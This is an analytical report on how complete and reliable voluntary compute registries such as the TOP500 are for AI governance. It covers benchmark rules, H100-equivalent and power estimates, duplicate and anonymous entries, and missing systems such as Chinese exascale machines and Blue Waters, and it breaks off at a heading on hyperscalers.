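# How complete and reliable can voluntary public registries of AI compute be?

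## What a compute register records and what governance would need from it

A compute register is a list of computing systems that gives the owner, location and capacity of each. It is voluntary if nobody has to report to it. The best-known voluntary register, the TOP500, has ranked the world's fastest computers since 1993 using results that owners and vendors choose to submit. Interest in such lists has grown since researchers and governments began to ask whether they could oversee artificial intelligence by overseeing the hardware it runs on. To do so, they would need to know who holds how much computing power, or "compute", and where, and an existing public list is the obvious place to look for that information.

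Yet the TOP500 omits most of the largest AI machines. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, leads the November 2026 edition (TOP500, 2026). The rest of the top ten consists of six machines at public laboratories and computing centres, two at the Italian energy company Eni and one, Eagle, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), from the Russian trade publisher Открытые системы. *Data centers*, a dataset that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from evidence such as satellite images and building permits, has a different top five, with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, followed by sites of Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft.

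None of these five is in the TOP500's top ten, and the difference in scale is large. LineShine runs on about 42 megawatts, according to Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026). Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts for its computing hardware. Microsoft appears in both rankings, with Eagle in the TOP500 and its Fairwater site in Atlanta in Epoch AI's. Eagle's published core count fits a system of 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips, while Epoch AI puts Fairwater at the equivalent of 769,000, about fifty times as many.

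### What an AI cluster is, and how people measure one

An AI cluster is a large number of AI chips connected by a fast network so that they can work on one task. The chips are graphics processors (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's, or a cloud company's own designs, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The network has to be fast because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI supercomputer as a machine that can support the training of large models, stands on one contiguous campus and had, when it started up, at least 1 percent of the speed of the fastest such machine. That threshold rises every year, so a new cluster that would have qualified in 2019 may be too small today.

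A compute register naturally starts with a count of chips. The first Colossus, the largest known cluster in March 2025, had 200,000. Pilz and colleagues convert such a count into a speed by multiplying it by the maker's advertised maximum for each chip in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine does per second. A chip of the kind in Colossus does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the whole cluster has a theoretical maximum of about 2 × 10²⁰. The supercomputer LineShine reached about 80 percent of its own theoretical maximum in the TOP500's test, according to the figures in *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (TOP500, 2026), so whoever keeps a register has to state whether each speed is measured or theoretical.

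Speed also depends on precision, meaning how many bits each number takes. Scientific programs mostly use 64 bits and AI mostly uses 16 or fewer, and AI chips process shorter numbers much faster. The TOP500 ranks machines by HPL (Linpack), which times the solution of a very large system of linear equations at 64 bits. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ranks second on HPL, behind LineShine, at 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In a companion test that allows shorter numbers for much of the work, El Capitan ranks first at 16.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about nine times its HPL speed. Открытые системы lists the top three machines in that test, and LineShine is not among them.

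The H100-equivalent is a unit for comparing different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines it as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, usually at 8-bit precision. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), 100,800 extra Nvidia B300 chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, add 255,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. In its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), nearly 500,000 of Amazon's weaker Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, come to 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.6 per chip. Two clusters with the same number of chips can therefore differ fourfold in H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't reflect how chips are networked, so chips in unconnected halls add up to the same figure as chips in a cluster. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also restricts "compute" to AI-specialised chips, so LineShine, which runs entirely on conventional processors,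 might not count at all.

Megawatts have the advantage that outsiders can estimate them even without the owner's cooperation, for instance from the cooling equipment at a site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware, excluding cooling. The last column below divides one of Epoch AI's estimates by the other.

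| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle ranks second by power and third by compute, because Trainium2 does less computing per watt than the chips at Abilene. Even the order by power is uncertain, because New Carlisle leads Abilene by a factor of less than 1.3, and Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

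### Why govern AI through compute, and what for

A computing cluster is harder to move or hide than a trained model, which anyone with the files can copy and send abroad. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the first Colossus cluster required $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. Inspectors can walk through such a building and count the hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call chips "the fundamental substrate of AI development" and add that few firms are involved in making them, so governments can monitor the supply chain. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025. Compute also affects what models can do. The amount used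 to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Pilz and colleagues consider that growth a major driver of progress.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge the main weak points in the argument. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed limit catches less each year. Distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model, lets a developer divide a large run among sites that look harmless individually. Developers would still need chips, but both developments lower the size of machine that a register would have to include, and small machines are the hardest to find.

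How much gaps in a register matter depends on what the register is for. Research statistics are the least demanding use. Pilz and colleagues used their dataset to show that companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, and they suggest that such figures help governments judge their national standing and plan electricity grids. Missing entries barely distort a statistic if they resemble the listed ones.

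An official who wants early warning of large training capacity has to learn of large machines in time but can ignore small ones. To enforce a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies, a regulator also has to connect machines with the work they did. Export control officers need to know where individual chips ended up, because they enforce bans on selling certain chips to certain buyers. Under an international agreement, states would declare their compute to each other. Scher and Thiergart plan for a well-resourced state that is trying to cheat, and a register that is good enough for statistics may be useless for catching such a state.

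### Chips, sites, clusters and training runs

A register has to be a register of something, and the choice decides which of these uses it can serve.

Export control needs a list of chips, ideally by serial number, so that a chip can be traced through resale and smuggling. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because covert sites may be hard to detect and distributed training can let many sites in effect act as one. But a list of chips alone does not show which of them work together.

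Sites are easier for outsiders to see. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and are generally less than 10 kilometres apart, even if no network connects them. A site may serve several customers or run many jobs at once, so its total compute is an upper limit on what any one customer or job can use there.

The TOP500 lists clusters, meaning machines that ran one test as a whole. A cluster can be smaller or larger than a site. Amazon's Project Rainier, which the AI company Anthropic uses, spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, according to an unnamed source in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). Albergotti describes Rainier as a single data centre, but Epoch AI lists New Carlisle, which is part of the project, separately, and under the "contiguous campus" rule of Pilz and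 colleagues, Rainier would count as several machines. The size of the world's largest cluster therefore depends partly on how "cluster" is defined.

Training runs are events, and a threshold usually applies to them. The compute that a run consumes is

number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

If chips achieve 40 percent of their peak performance, the 200,000 chips of the first Colossus would cross a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. A group of 5,000 similar chips would need nineteen months. Twenty such groups working together from different places would need 29 days if the distance between them did not slow them down, but a register of clusters above 10,000 chips would list none of them. A register of capacity therefore shows who could have crossed a threshold alone, but not who actually crossed it.

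Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to close that gap. A data centre logs what its chips did, a verifier checks the entries, and the operator then tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This works only if the verifier already knows about all the chips.

### Six tests for a register

Since the uses differ so much, a single grade for a register would mislead. Six tests cover what they require.

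1. Coverage is the share of all existing compute, or of all systems above a given size, that the register contains.
2. Coverage of the largest systems needs a figure of its own, because a list can be thin overall and good at the top. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts its own dataset at 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Its compilers looked for the largest sites first, however, and think it unlikely that many bigger ones escaped them.
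3. Correctness is whether the entries for the listed systems are true: the owner, the place, and the capacity in the unit given.
4. Timeliness is the delay between a change in the world and a change in the register. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*. At that rate a list that appears every six months understates the record by a factor of about 1.8 just before each new edition.
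5. Knowledge of use means knowing who runs what on the machine. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle and Anthropic uses them; Colossus 2 has one owner and three users in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Ownership is so poor a guide that the organisation built a separate tool, which it presents in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, to estimate who uses the compute.
6. Resistance to concealment is whether the register would still work if an owner set out to deceive it. An owner who wants to stay off a voluntary list only has to keep silent. LineShine was on no edition of the TOP500 before June 2026, when it entered in first place.

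Coverage and correctness are the easiest of these to confuse, but a register can be entirely correct and still miss most of a country's compute. In a hypothetical country with twelve AI clusters, ten belong to universities and public agencies and have 10,000 H100-equivalents each, while two belong to companies and have 300,000 each. The universities and agencies all register, and neither company does. Inspectors count the chips in the ten registered clusters and find every entry exact, so correctness is perfect. The register covers 83 percent of the clusters but only 14 percent of the compute, or 100,000 of 700,000 H100-equivalents. It includes no cluster above 100,000.

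The same error affects estimates of growth. Suppose that over the next year the public clusters grow by 10 percent and the companies double theirs. The register would show growth of 10 percent, while the country's compute would have grown by 87 percent. Pilz and colleagues similarly judged the TOP500's voluntary submissions too sparse for a reliable analysis of trends in AI computing.

In the reverse case, the two companies register, the public owners drop out, and both companies overstate their capacity by a fifth. Every capacity figure on the list is wrong, but the list covers 86 percent of the country's compute, including its two largest clusters. An official looking for large training capacity would find it much more useful than the accurate list.

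The inspectors in the first case also could not have found the two missing clusters by inspecting the ten registered ones more thoroughly. An auditor can check whether a register's entries are correct by visiting the listed machines, but checking its coverage requires a count of machines made independently of the list.

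## How the TOP500 collects and checks its data

The TOP500 started as a source of market statistics, and its rules still suit that purpose best. From 1986 Hans Meuer, one of its founders, published yearly counts of the machines installed by the main makers of vector computers, the supercomputers of the time. TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* explains that these counts had lost their use by 1993 because the fastest and slowest models differed so widely in speed. The organisers therefore began to rank individual machines by a speed test, using data from a questionnaire sent to experts, manufacturers and users. They planned the first list as a one-off for a small conference in Mannheim, but compiled a second later that year. According to TOP500, comparing the two was so useful that they carried on.

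Buyers, sellers and users of supercomputers wanted these statistics. The procedure was not designed to find machines whose owners preferred not to disclose them.

### From submission to publication

The submitter, who may be the machine's owner or vendor, opens an account on the list's website and fills in a form. In its call for participation, TOP500 (2026) asks for the manufacturer, the model, the customer's full name, the location, the year of installation or last major update, the field of application, the number and type of processors, and the memory. In principle, these fields cover owner, location and capacity, but they cover use only in outline, because "field of application" means a type of customer, such as a university, and a typical task, such as geophysics. Some entries also lack a power figure, such as the one for Microsoft's Eagle in the June 2026 table in TOP500's *Highlights*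 (2026).

Submitters confirm that their information is correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. They also agree that Prometeus GmbH, the company that runs the list, may include, rank or remove a system as it sees fit, without giving a reason, and that no court may review its decision. A private ranking can work that way, but a regulator that attached legal duties to an entry would normally have to give reasons and allow appeals.

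For the November list, submitters must enter a system by 24 October and have it installed by 1 November, also the last day to submit a better test result. For the June list, these deadlines are 5 and 12 June. A system installed on 2 November therefore cannot appear until the following June, more than seven months later.

### The HPL run

The TOP500 ranks computers by their speed at running HPL, a freely available program that solves n linear equations with n unknowns. HPL fills the equations with random numbers and solves them much as a school pupil would solve a pair such as x + 2y = 5 and 4x + 2y = 8.

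1. The program looks for the largest coefficient of the first unknown, here the 4, and moves that equation to the top. Mathematicians call this partial pivoting. It avoids division by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors.
2. It subtracts a multiple of the top equation from each equation below, so that the first unknown disappears from them. Here it subtracts a quarter of 4x + 2y = 8 from x + 2y = 5, which leaves 1.5y = 3.
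3. It repeats both steps on the equations that remain, until the last one has a single unknown. The coefficients left at the end form a triangular table, U, and the multipliers, such as the quarter, form another, L. Hence the name LU factorisation.
4. It solves the last equation, y = 2, and works back up to x = 1.

Nearly all the work is in the elimination. When m equations remain below the top one, the program has to update m² coefficients, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each, or 2m² operations. Adding these up for every m from n − 1 down to 1 gives about ⅔n³. The last step needs only a multiple of n² operations, which hardly matters when n is in the millions. The measured speed is then

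speed ≈ ⅔n³ ÷ running time in seconds,

and the best speed that a machine achieves is its Rmax, the figure by which the TOP500 ranks it.

Submitters choose n, the number of equations. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises them to use the largest problem that fits in memory and suggests filling 80 percent of it as a rule of thumb. The amount of arithmetic grows with the cube of n but the amount of data only with its square, so a larger problem keeps the processors busier. For example, the coefficients of 20 million equations would fill 3.2 petabytes of memory, and a machine as fast as LineShine would need about 40 minutes to solve them.

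The formula counts ⅔n³ operations for every run, so a method that needs fewer would make the machine look faster than it is. The rules therefore forbid Strassen's algorithm, a shortcut for multiplying large tables of numbers. They also forbid solving the equations at low precision and then refining the answer, and using whole numbers to imitate 64-bit arithmetic in software. Both methods would help chips that, like AI chips, are much better at short numbers than at long ones. The program also checks its solution by putting it back into the equations, and the remaining error must stay within a bound that only 64-bit arithmetic can meet. This test catches faulty computing but is a weak defence against false reporting, since submitters run the program themselves and send in the output.

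The list also gives Rpeak, the theoretical maximum speed, which anyone can calculate by multiplying the number of cores, their clock rate and the operations each core can do per clock cycle. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores at 1.55 gigahertz, so its published peak of 2.736 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) implies 128 operations per core per cycle. El Capitan has a higher peak, 2.821 exaflop/s, but ranks second because it reached 1.809 exaflop/s in the test, or 64 percent of its peak, while LineShine reached 2.198, or 80 percent.

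Rmax is also more useful to a compute register than Rpeak because a genuine Rmax is evidence that a cluster exists and works as a single system. To produce it, the processors, memory and network must work together for the whole run, whereas a vendor can calculate Rpeak before the machine is assembled. Pilz and colleagues' estimates for AI supercomputers are the same kind of figure as Rpeak, because they multiply chip counts by advertised speeds.

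Even so, some Rmax values in the list were not measured on the machine listed. TOP500's description of its table mentions a few cases in which the organisers interpolated between results for two sizes of a computer model or adjusted a result for clock speed. Where they received no data, they used the result of the next smaller system.

### Checking the entries

The organisers compare different sources of information. They also draw a random sample of the first 500 systems in their database and ask whoever supplied the data to put them in direct contact with the site so they can verify the details. They reserve the right to verify test results independently, and they acknowledge that "errors are bound to exist". The call for participation does not include the sample size or the errors found in past samples.

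Contacting the site helps the organisers catch a vendor who exaggerates what a customer bought. This helps less when the owner submitted the entry, because the organisers are then asking the same organisation twice. The rules do not provide for routine visits to count the hardware.

Even a perfect check of this kind would measure only errors in the listed entries. If the organisers contacted 50 of the 500 sites and found two false entries, they would estimate that 4 percent of the list, or 20 entries, are false, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13 percent. More calls could narrow that range. But the sample can't show whether 100 or 10,000 machines are missing, because a machine outside the database can't be selected.

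Researchers could use an independent second list to estimate how many machines the TOP500 omits. If the second list contained 40 machines fast enough for the TOP500 and only ten of them were in the ranking, the ranking would cover about a quarter of such machines. This estimate holds only if owners who submit to the TOP500 are no more likely than other owners to have their machines on the second list.

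Two further rules deliberately leave machines out. The first limits the combined speed of a vendor's own installations to 5 percent of the total speed the vendor has installed. A vendor that has installed 1,000 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s) can list at most 50 petaflop/s on its own premises. This keeps vendors from raising their market share with machines they haven't sold. A regulator would want those machines on the list, since they compute as fast as any others.

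Applied literally, the cap would also exclude nearly all the computers owned by companies that build them for their own data centres. Yet the June 2026 table lists Microsoft Azure as both the maker and the site of Eagle, so the organisers either apply the cap loosely or do not count Microsoft as a vendor for this purpose.

The other rule restricts the ranking to general-purpose systems, meaning those that can solve a range of scientific problems. The organisers disqualify any system built mainly to achieve a high rank or assembled only for the test. Eagle shows that a cluster of Nvidia's AI chips can qualify. A cluster of chips too specialised for scientific work might not qualify, even if its owner submitted it.

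### Duplicates and anonymous owners in June 2018

The rules did not prevent a practice that distorted the list for several editions. A vendor would run HPL on one machine, count how many of the same model it had sold, and submit an entry for each. According to *Distortions, Trends and Quirks in the June 2018 TOP500 List* (Jones, 2018), 124 entries in that edition were identical copies of other entries. Jones, a supercomputing consultant, removed the copies, which left 376 entries.

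| June 2018 | All 500 entries | Share | Without copies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 117 | 23.4% | 61 | 16.2% |
| HPE | 79 | 15.8% | 62 | 16.5% |

Lenovo lost 56 entries and fell from first place to just behind HPE, which it had led by a wide margin. Jones thinks HPE had probably also sold many identical machines but chose not to submit them all. If so, Lenovo's lead in the published list came partly from a difference in which machines the two companies chose to submit.

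Whether the copies were errors depends on what the list is for. Jones considers them acceptable, even necessary, in a count of market share, because the machines had been sold. They don't belong in a list of acknowledged test runs, because nobody had run the test on those machines. Someone who wants to know how much compute exists would side with the vendors and keep the copies, with a note that the speed comes from a sister machine. Deleting them makes the list more exact but less complete. Only some vendors submitted copies, so the list omitted some machines that had been sold and included others that had not been tested.

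The same edition had 283 anonymous entries, more than half of the list. Jones estimated that about 238 of them belonged to unnamed companies in cloud computing, IT services and web hosting. The other 45 had labels such as "Energy Company (A)", and readers could sometimes guess the owner. An energy company in Italy, for example, was probably Eni. Even a couple of universities were anonymous. Of the 284 systems under "Industry", only 16 had a named owner that was not a cloud provider. The list gave no application area for 97 percent of all systems.

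An anonymous entry can still be correct, and it adds to the total. But it is little use for oversight, because an official reading it does not know whom to contact. It is also harder for outsiders such as journalists or rivals to check, because they cannot compare it with other facts about the company. Owners could easily have a machine counted without giving their name, and in 2018 most of them did so.

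### One machine, several speeds

The greatest obstacle to using the TOP500 for AI is that its test, HPL, uses 64-bit arithmetic. A companion test, HPL-MxP, which El Capitan leads, mixes precisions. It factorises the equations with lower-precision numbers, which accounts for most of the arithmetic and gives a rough solution. It then measures the remaining error at 64 bits, calculates a correction, and repeats this until the answer is as accurate as HPL's. The rules of the main ranking forbid this method.

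| Machine (June 2026) | HPL, exaflop/s | Rank | HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | Rank | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 1 | 7.92 | 4 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 2 | 16.7 | 1 | 9.2 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 3 | 11.4 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 4 | 11.6 | 2 | 11.5 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | 5 | 7.92 | 5 | 7.9 |
| CHIE-4 | 0.135 | 21 | 3.3 | 7 | 24.4 |

LineShine is about a fifth faster than El Capitan on HPL but less than half as fast on HPL-MxP. TOP500 attributes LineShine's modest gain from HPL to HPL-MxP to its lack of accelerators for low-precision arithmetic. JUPITER Booster, in Germany, scores less than half as high as LineShine on HPL but almost the same on HPL-MxP.

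CHIE-4 is the clearest example because its owner, the Japanese company SoftBank, built it from Nvidia B200 chips, which are made for AI. LineShine is sixteen times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP. CHIE-4 is 21st in the main ranking, so an official looking there for large AI capacity might well miss it.

A third test, HPCG, widens the spread further. It imitates programs that spend much of their time moving data, and LineShine leads that ranking too, with 0.022 exaflop/s. The machine's official speeds therefore differ by a factor of up to 360. All three are correct, so a threshold in FLOP/s would be meaningless unless the rule named the test and the precision.

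HPL-MxP is closer to AI work than HPL is, but it still solves a system of equations to 64-bit accuracy, which training a language model does not require. A machine's HPL-MxP score is a better guide to its AI capacity than its HPL rank, but still an imperfect one.

### Why the November 2026 list hardly changed

The November 2026 edition has only 27 new systems, which TOP500 (2026) describes as the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The top ten are the same as in June. The total speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4 percent in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s, according to *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю* (Карасёв, 2026), from the Russian news site ServerNews. The minimum speed on the list rose by 7.3 percent, to 2.857 petaflop/s, because each new entry pushes out a machine at the bottom. The fastest new system, HANGANG at the Korean research institute KISTI, entered in twelfth place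 with 342.6 petaflop/s and accounts for about two-fifths of the growth in total speed.

In June, TOP500 put the list's total performance at 18.73 exaflop/s, up 25 percent from 14.99 the previous November. LineShine contributed 2.2 of the additional 3.7 exaflop/s. Without it, the total would have grown by about 10 percent. More than half of the growth in this worldwide total therefore depended on one owner's decision to submit one machine.

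The organisers believe that the world is still building large computers but that growth is moving to "AI factories", the industry's term for large AI data centres, according to a Network World report cited by 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. They also see a shift from capability systems, which tackle one very large problem, to capacity systems, which handle a large volume of work. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, also links the low turnover to the amount of new hardware going into AI data centres.

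The explanation is plausible, but the list alone cannot confirm it, because turnover falls in the same way whether owners build fewer machines or build as many as before and submit fewer. Distinguishing between the two requires outside data. Epoch AI estimates that the AI compute added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Given that estimate, the list's growth of 4.4 percent in half a year is useful evidence about the scientific machines whose owners still submit them, but very weak evidence about AI clusters.

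### Open data and a series of 33 years

The list is still an unusually good source on traditional supercomputers. The website of TOP500 (2026) has all 68 editions since June 1993, and anyone can extract sublists and statistics from the database for free. Despite his criticism, Jones calls the supercomputing field lucky to have data that the same people have gathered twice a year in a consistent way, including each machine's technology, vendor, speed and location.

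His analysis supports publishing individual entries. He could find the 124 copies because the entries were public and he could compare them. If the organisers had released only totals and market shares, readers would have seen Lenovo far ahead but could not have found out why. A confidential register would need inspectors to do the checking that an outsider did here.

The stable method matters as much. Because the rules fix the precision and the number of operations, researchers can compare machines from different decades in one unit and interpret a machine's speed even if they have never heard of its owner. A new AI registry would have no such history, and it could not build one if its operators changed the unit with every generation of chips.

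Because HPL stays the same, it suits each new generation of AI hardware less well. The organisers have added other rankings instead of changing HPL, which preserves the series. The additional tests are also voluntary, and owners take them up unevenly. For example, JUPITER Booster, the fifth-fastest machine on the June 2026 list, had no HPCG result.

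## Which systems are missing, and why

The TOP500 does not record an owner's decision not to submit a machine. Outsiders learn about missing machines from scientific papers, grant records, company announcements and leaks, and, for one intelligence agency, from old editions of the list. Owners have quite different reasons for staying out, and a better register could overcome some of them more easily than others.

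### China's shrinking count

The June 2020 edition of the TOP500 listed 226 Chinese systems, nearly half the total. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics counted 134 in June 2023 and 63 in November 2024, and Balci (2026), in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, found 40 shortly before the Chinese supercomputer LineShine joined the list. By November 2026 there were 18, which put China seventh, while the United States led with 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

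The number of Chinese systems on the list fell by about nine-tenths mostly because Chinese owners largely stopped submitting new machines, not because they scrapped old ones. The minimum speed rises with every edition, so a machine can drop out without changing. By Карасёв's figures, one with 2.7 petaflop/s did so between June and November 2026. Where owners keep submitting, new entries replace the old ones. The United States, for example, had 143 systems on the list in 2017 and has slightly more today. Vendors' duplicate entries may also have inflated the Chinese count of 226.

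Sources disagree even on the date of the withdrawal. Lockwood's *ISC'26 recap* (2026), a supercomputing specialist's account of the June conference, dates it to 2016. The news site insideHPC gives 2017, Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) gives 2019, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023. The two earliest dates cannot be right for Chinese systems as a whole, because the number on the list rose from 202 in 2017 to 226 in 2020, which required new entries. They fit the largest machines better, since Sunway TaihuLight, which entered in first place in 2016, was the last Chinese machine to lead the list before LineShine.

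### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

Missing machines are harder to count than missing entries, and outsiders know only a few of them by name. Two Chinese computers, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, ran HPL at more than an exaflop/s in March 2021, according to The Next Platform, a trade publication that first heard of the results from a contact at a Chinese facility and confirmed them that October. Data Center Dynamics gives estimates of 1.05 exaflop/s sustained for OceanLight and 1.3 for Tianhe-3. Either would have taken first place, with more than twice the 0.442 exaflop/s of the leader at the time, Japan's Fugaku. If both still run, they would rank fourth and fifth today and add 12 percent to the list's total speed.

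The teams behind these machines partly disclosed them by describing scientific work in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputer applications. Such a paper is good evidence that a machine exists and can run a demanding program, but weak evidence of its HPL speed. American experts credited the Sunway machine with 39 million cores, more than four times as many as Frontier has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. Cores vary widely in speed, though. By the figures in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), a TaihuLight core has a peak of about 12 billion FLOP/s and a LineShine core about 200 billion. At those rates, 39 million cores could have a combined peak of anywhere from 0.5 to nearly 8 exaflop/s. The published estimates depend on test results that outsiders cannot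 examine.

Jack Dongarra, one of the TOP500's organisers, told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese colleagues had said they were not allowed to submit their systems. *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* (Chik, 2022) cites a Chinese scientist who blamed "trade frictions" with the United States. The Next Platform gathered opinions from national laboratories in three regions and could not confirm a single reason. Some of its sources suspected that China did not want to take first place and then lose it within months to Frontier, which arrived later than they expected.

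These accounts are compatible, because Dongarra's is about who made the decision and the others are about why. Fear of sanctions is the most common explanation. In 2026 James Lin, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, showed a conference audience that Chinese centres on the TOP500 had ended up on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Lockwood took this to confirm that the United States had used the ranking to pick its targets.

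The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the largest centres would have attracted American attention even without a ranking. The restrictions of April 2021 also hit the laboratories and vendors behind OceanLight and Tianhe-3, even though neither system ever appeared on the list. Still, a Chinese official who believed that listing a system would lead to sanctions had reason enough to forbid it.

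China's own ranking, the Top 100, fills only part of the gap. The top machine in its 2024 edition, at 488 petaflop/s, would have ranked fifth in the TOP500 of the time, but Data Center Dynamics notes that the entry names neither the machine nor the centre that runs it. The next two machines, at 208 and 125 petaflop/s, belong to "a network company". All three are faster than any Chinese machine then on the TOP500. But the Top 100 also omits the exascale machines, so an official who merged the two lists would still miss the largest systems and would not know who owned the next largest.

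### LineShine's submission

LineShine was publicly known before it entered the TOP500 in June 2026. Jon Peddie Research had reported a claim of 2 exaflop/s, and papers on work done with the machine had circulated for months, according to Lockwood. The submission added a speed measured on a test with publicly known rules.

The most direct explanation comes from Dongarra, who inspected the machine. Its designers told him in China that they had built it without government funding and therefore felt free to submit it, according to a New York Times report that appears in World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. The claim is surprising because LineShine stands in a national supercomputing centre, and its chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs that centre and another in Guangzhou (Shenzhen Government Online, 2026). A company,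 Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, helped build the machine and may have paid for it, but nobody at the June conference named a sponsor. Lockwood also heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission. If so, the submission was one group of scientists' achievement, and outsiders can infer little from it about government policy.

Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* offers a different reason: the design is Chinese throughout, so Washington has no Western parts to cut off. That probably overstates the design's independence, since the processors use an instruction set from the British company Arm, and Lockwood thinks foreign factories may have done some of the manufacturing or assembly. On the day of the announcement, Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, called for tighter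 controls on conventional processors for China, the kind of response that earlier silence was supposed to prevent.

Goodrich also believes that China wanted to persuade the world that export controls are useless. Lin openly conveyed a similar message at the conference, though in friendlier terms. An owner with this motive will submit an impressive machine but leave out awkward details. LineShine's designers have not disclosed who made the processors or by what process, which export control officers would want to know more than anything else in the entry.

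Apart from one submission, the organisers reported no big Chinese system in November 2026. Карасёв mentions one new Chinese entry, a cloud platform from the state telecommunications company China Telecom, which also uses Chinese processors and accelerators. Relations between the organisers and Chinese contributors may not get easier. The organisers are handing the TOP500 over to a professional society's supercomputing group, and Lockwood notes that its governing body will have American, European, Japanese and Middle Eastern representatives but no Chinese ones.

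### Blue Waters

An owner can also leave a system out for reasons other than secrecy. In November 2012 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois finished installing Blue Waters and declined to enter it in the TOP500 list. Information about the machine was already public. NCSA's *Blue Waters history* records a $208 million grant from the National Science Foundation in 2007, an open house with more than 1,000 visitors in 2010, and the exact number of racks of each type. By January 2013 four large scientific programs had run on it at more than 1 petaflop/s, and a fifth had reached 2.2 petaflop/s.

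Bill Kramer, the project's deputy director, explained the decision in *Top problems with the TOP500* (2012). HPL solves dense systems of equations, in which every unknown can appear in every equation. Kramer argued that this is only one of many methods scientists use, and that most of their programs depend at least as much on memory and the network as on processor speed. He therefore thought the ranking does harm when centres buy machines to suit it. For the same money, he wrote, NCSA could have filled Blue Waters with GPUs, spent less on memory and storage, and had three to four times the peak speed. That would almost certainly have put the machine at the top of the list for some time, but many of the scientists it was meant for would have found it very hard to program.

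Kramer, who kept Blue Waters off the TOP500, also complained that some machines had entered the list while still being assembled in a factory, or months before anyone could use them, so an entry did not always mean available compute. He also objected that the list did not give costs, although rank depends heavily on budget. He wanted more disclosure than the TOP500 requires, with owners reporting the price, memory and storage of each machine, and only after it had gone into full service.

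He argues persuasively that HPL is a poor measure of scientific value, but that is not a reason to avoid listing machines. The TOP500 combines the measure and the list because it normally requires a test result for entry. A compute register could record the owner, location and hardware without any test, but it would then lack the proof that an HPL run gives of a working cluster. For Blue Waters, that loss would have been small because NCSA published the speeds of real applications.

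Blue Waters was missing from all fifteen TOP500 lists published between November 2012 and the end of its service for the National Science Foundation in December 2019. Yet it was one of the country's best-documented public computers, and a researcher could easily have found it through the foundation's grants. Kramer added that many government and industry sites also stay out and "we just never hear about them". His remark is a useful warning from an insider, but he gave no number or names, so it cannot be used to estimate how many systems are missing.

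### Hyperscalers and AI companies

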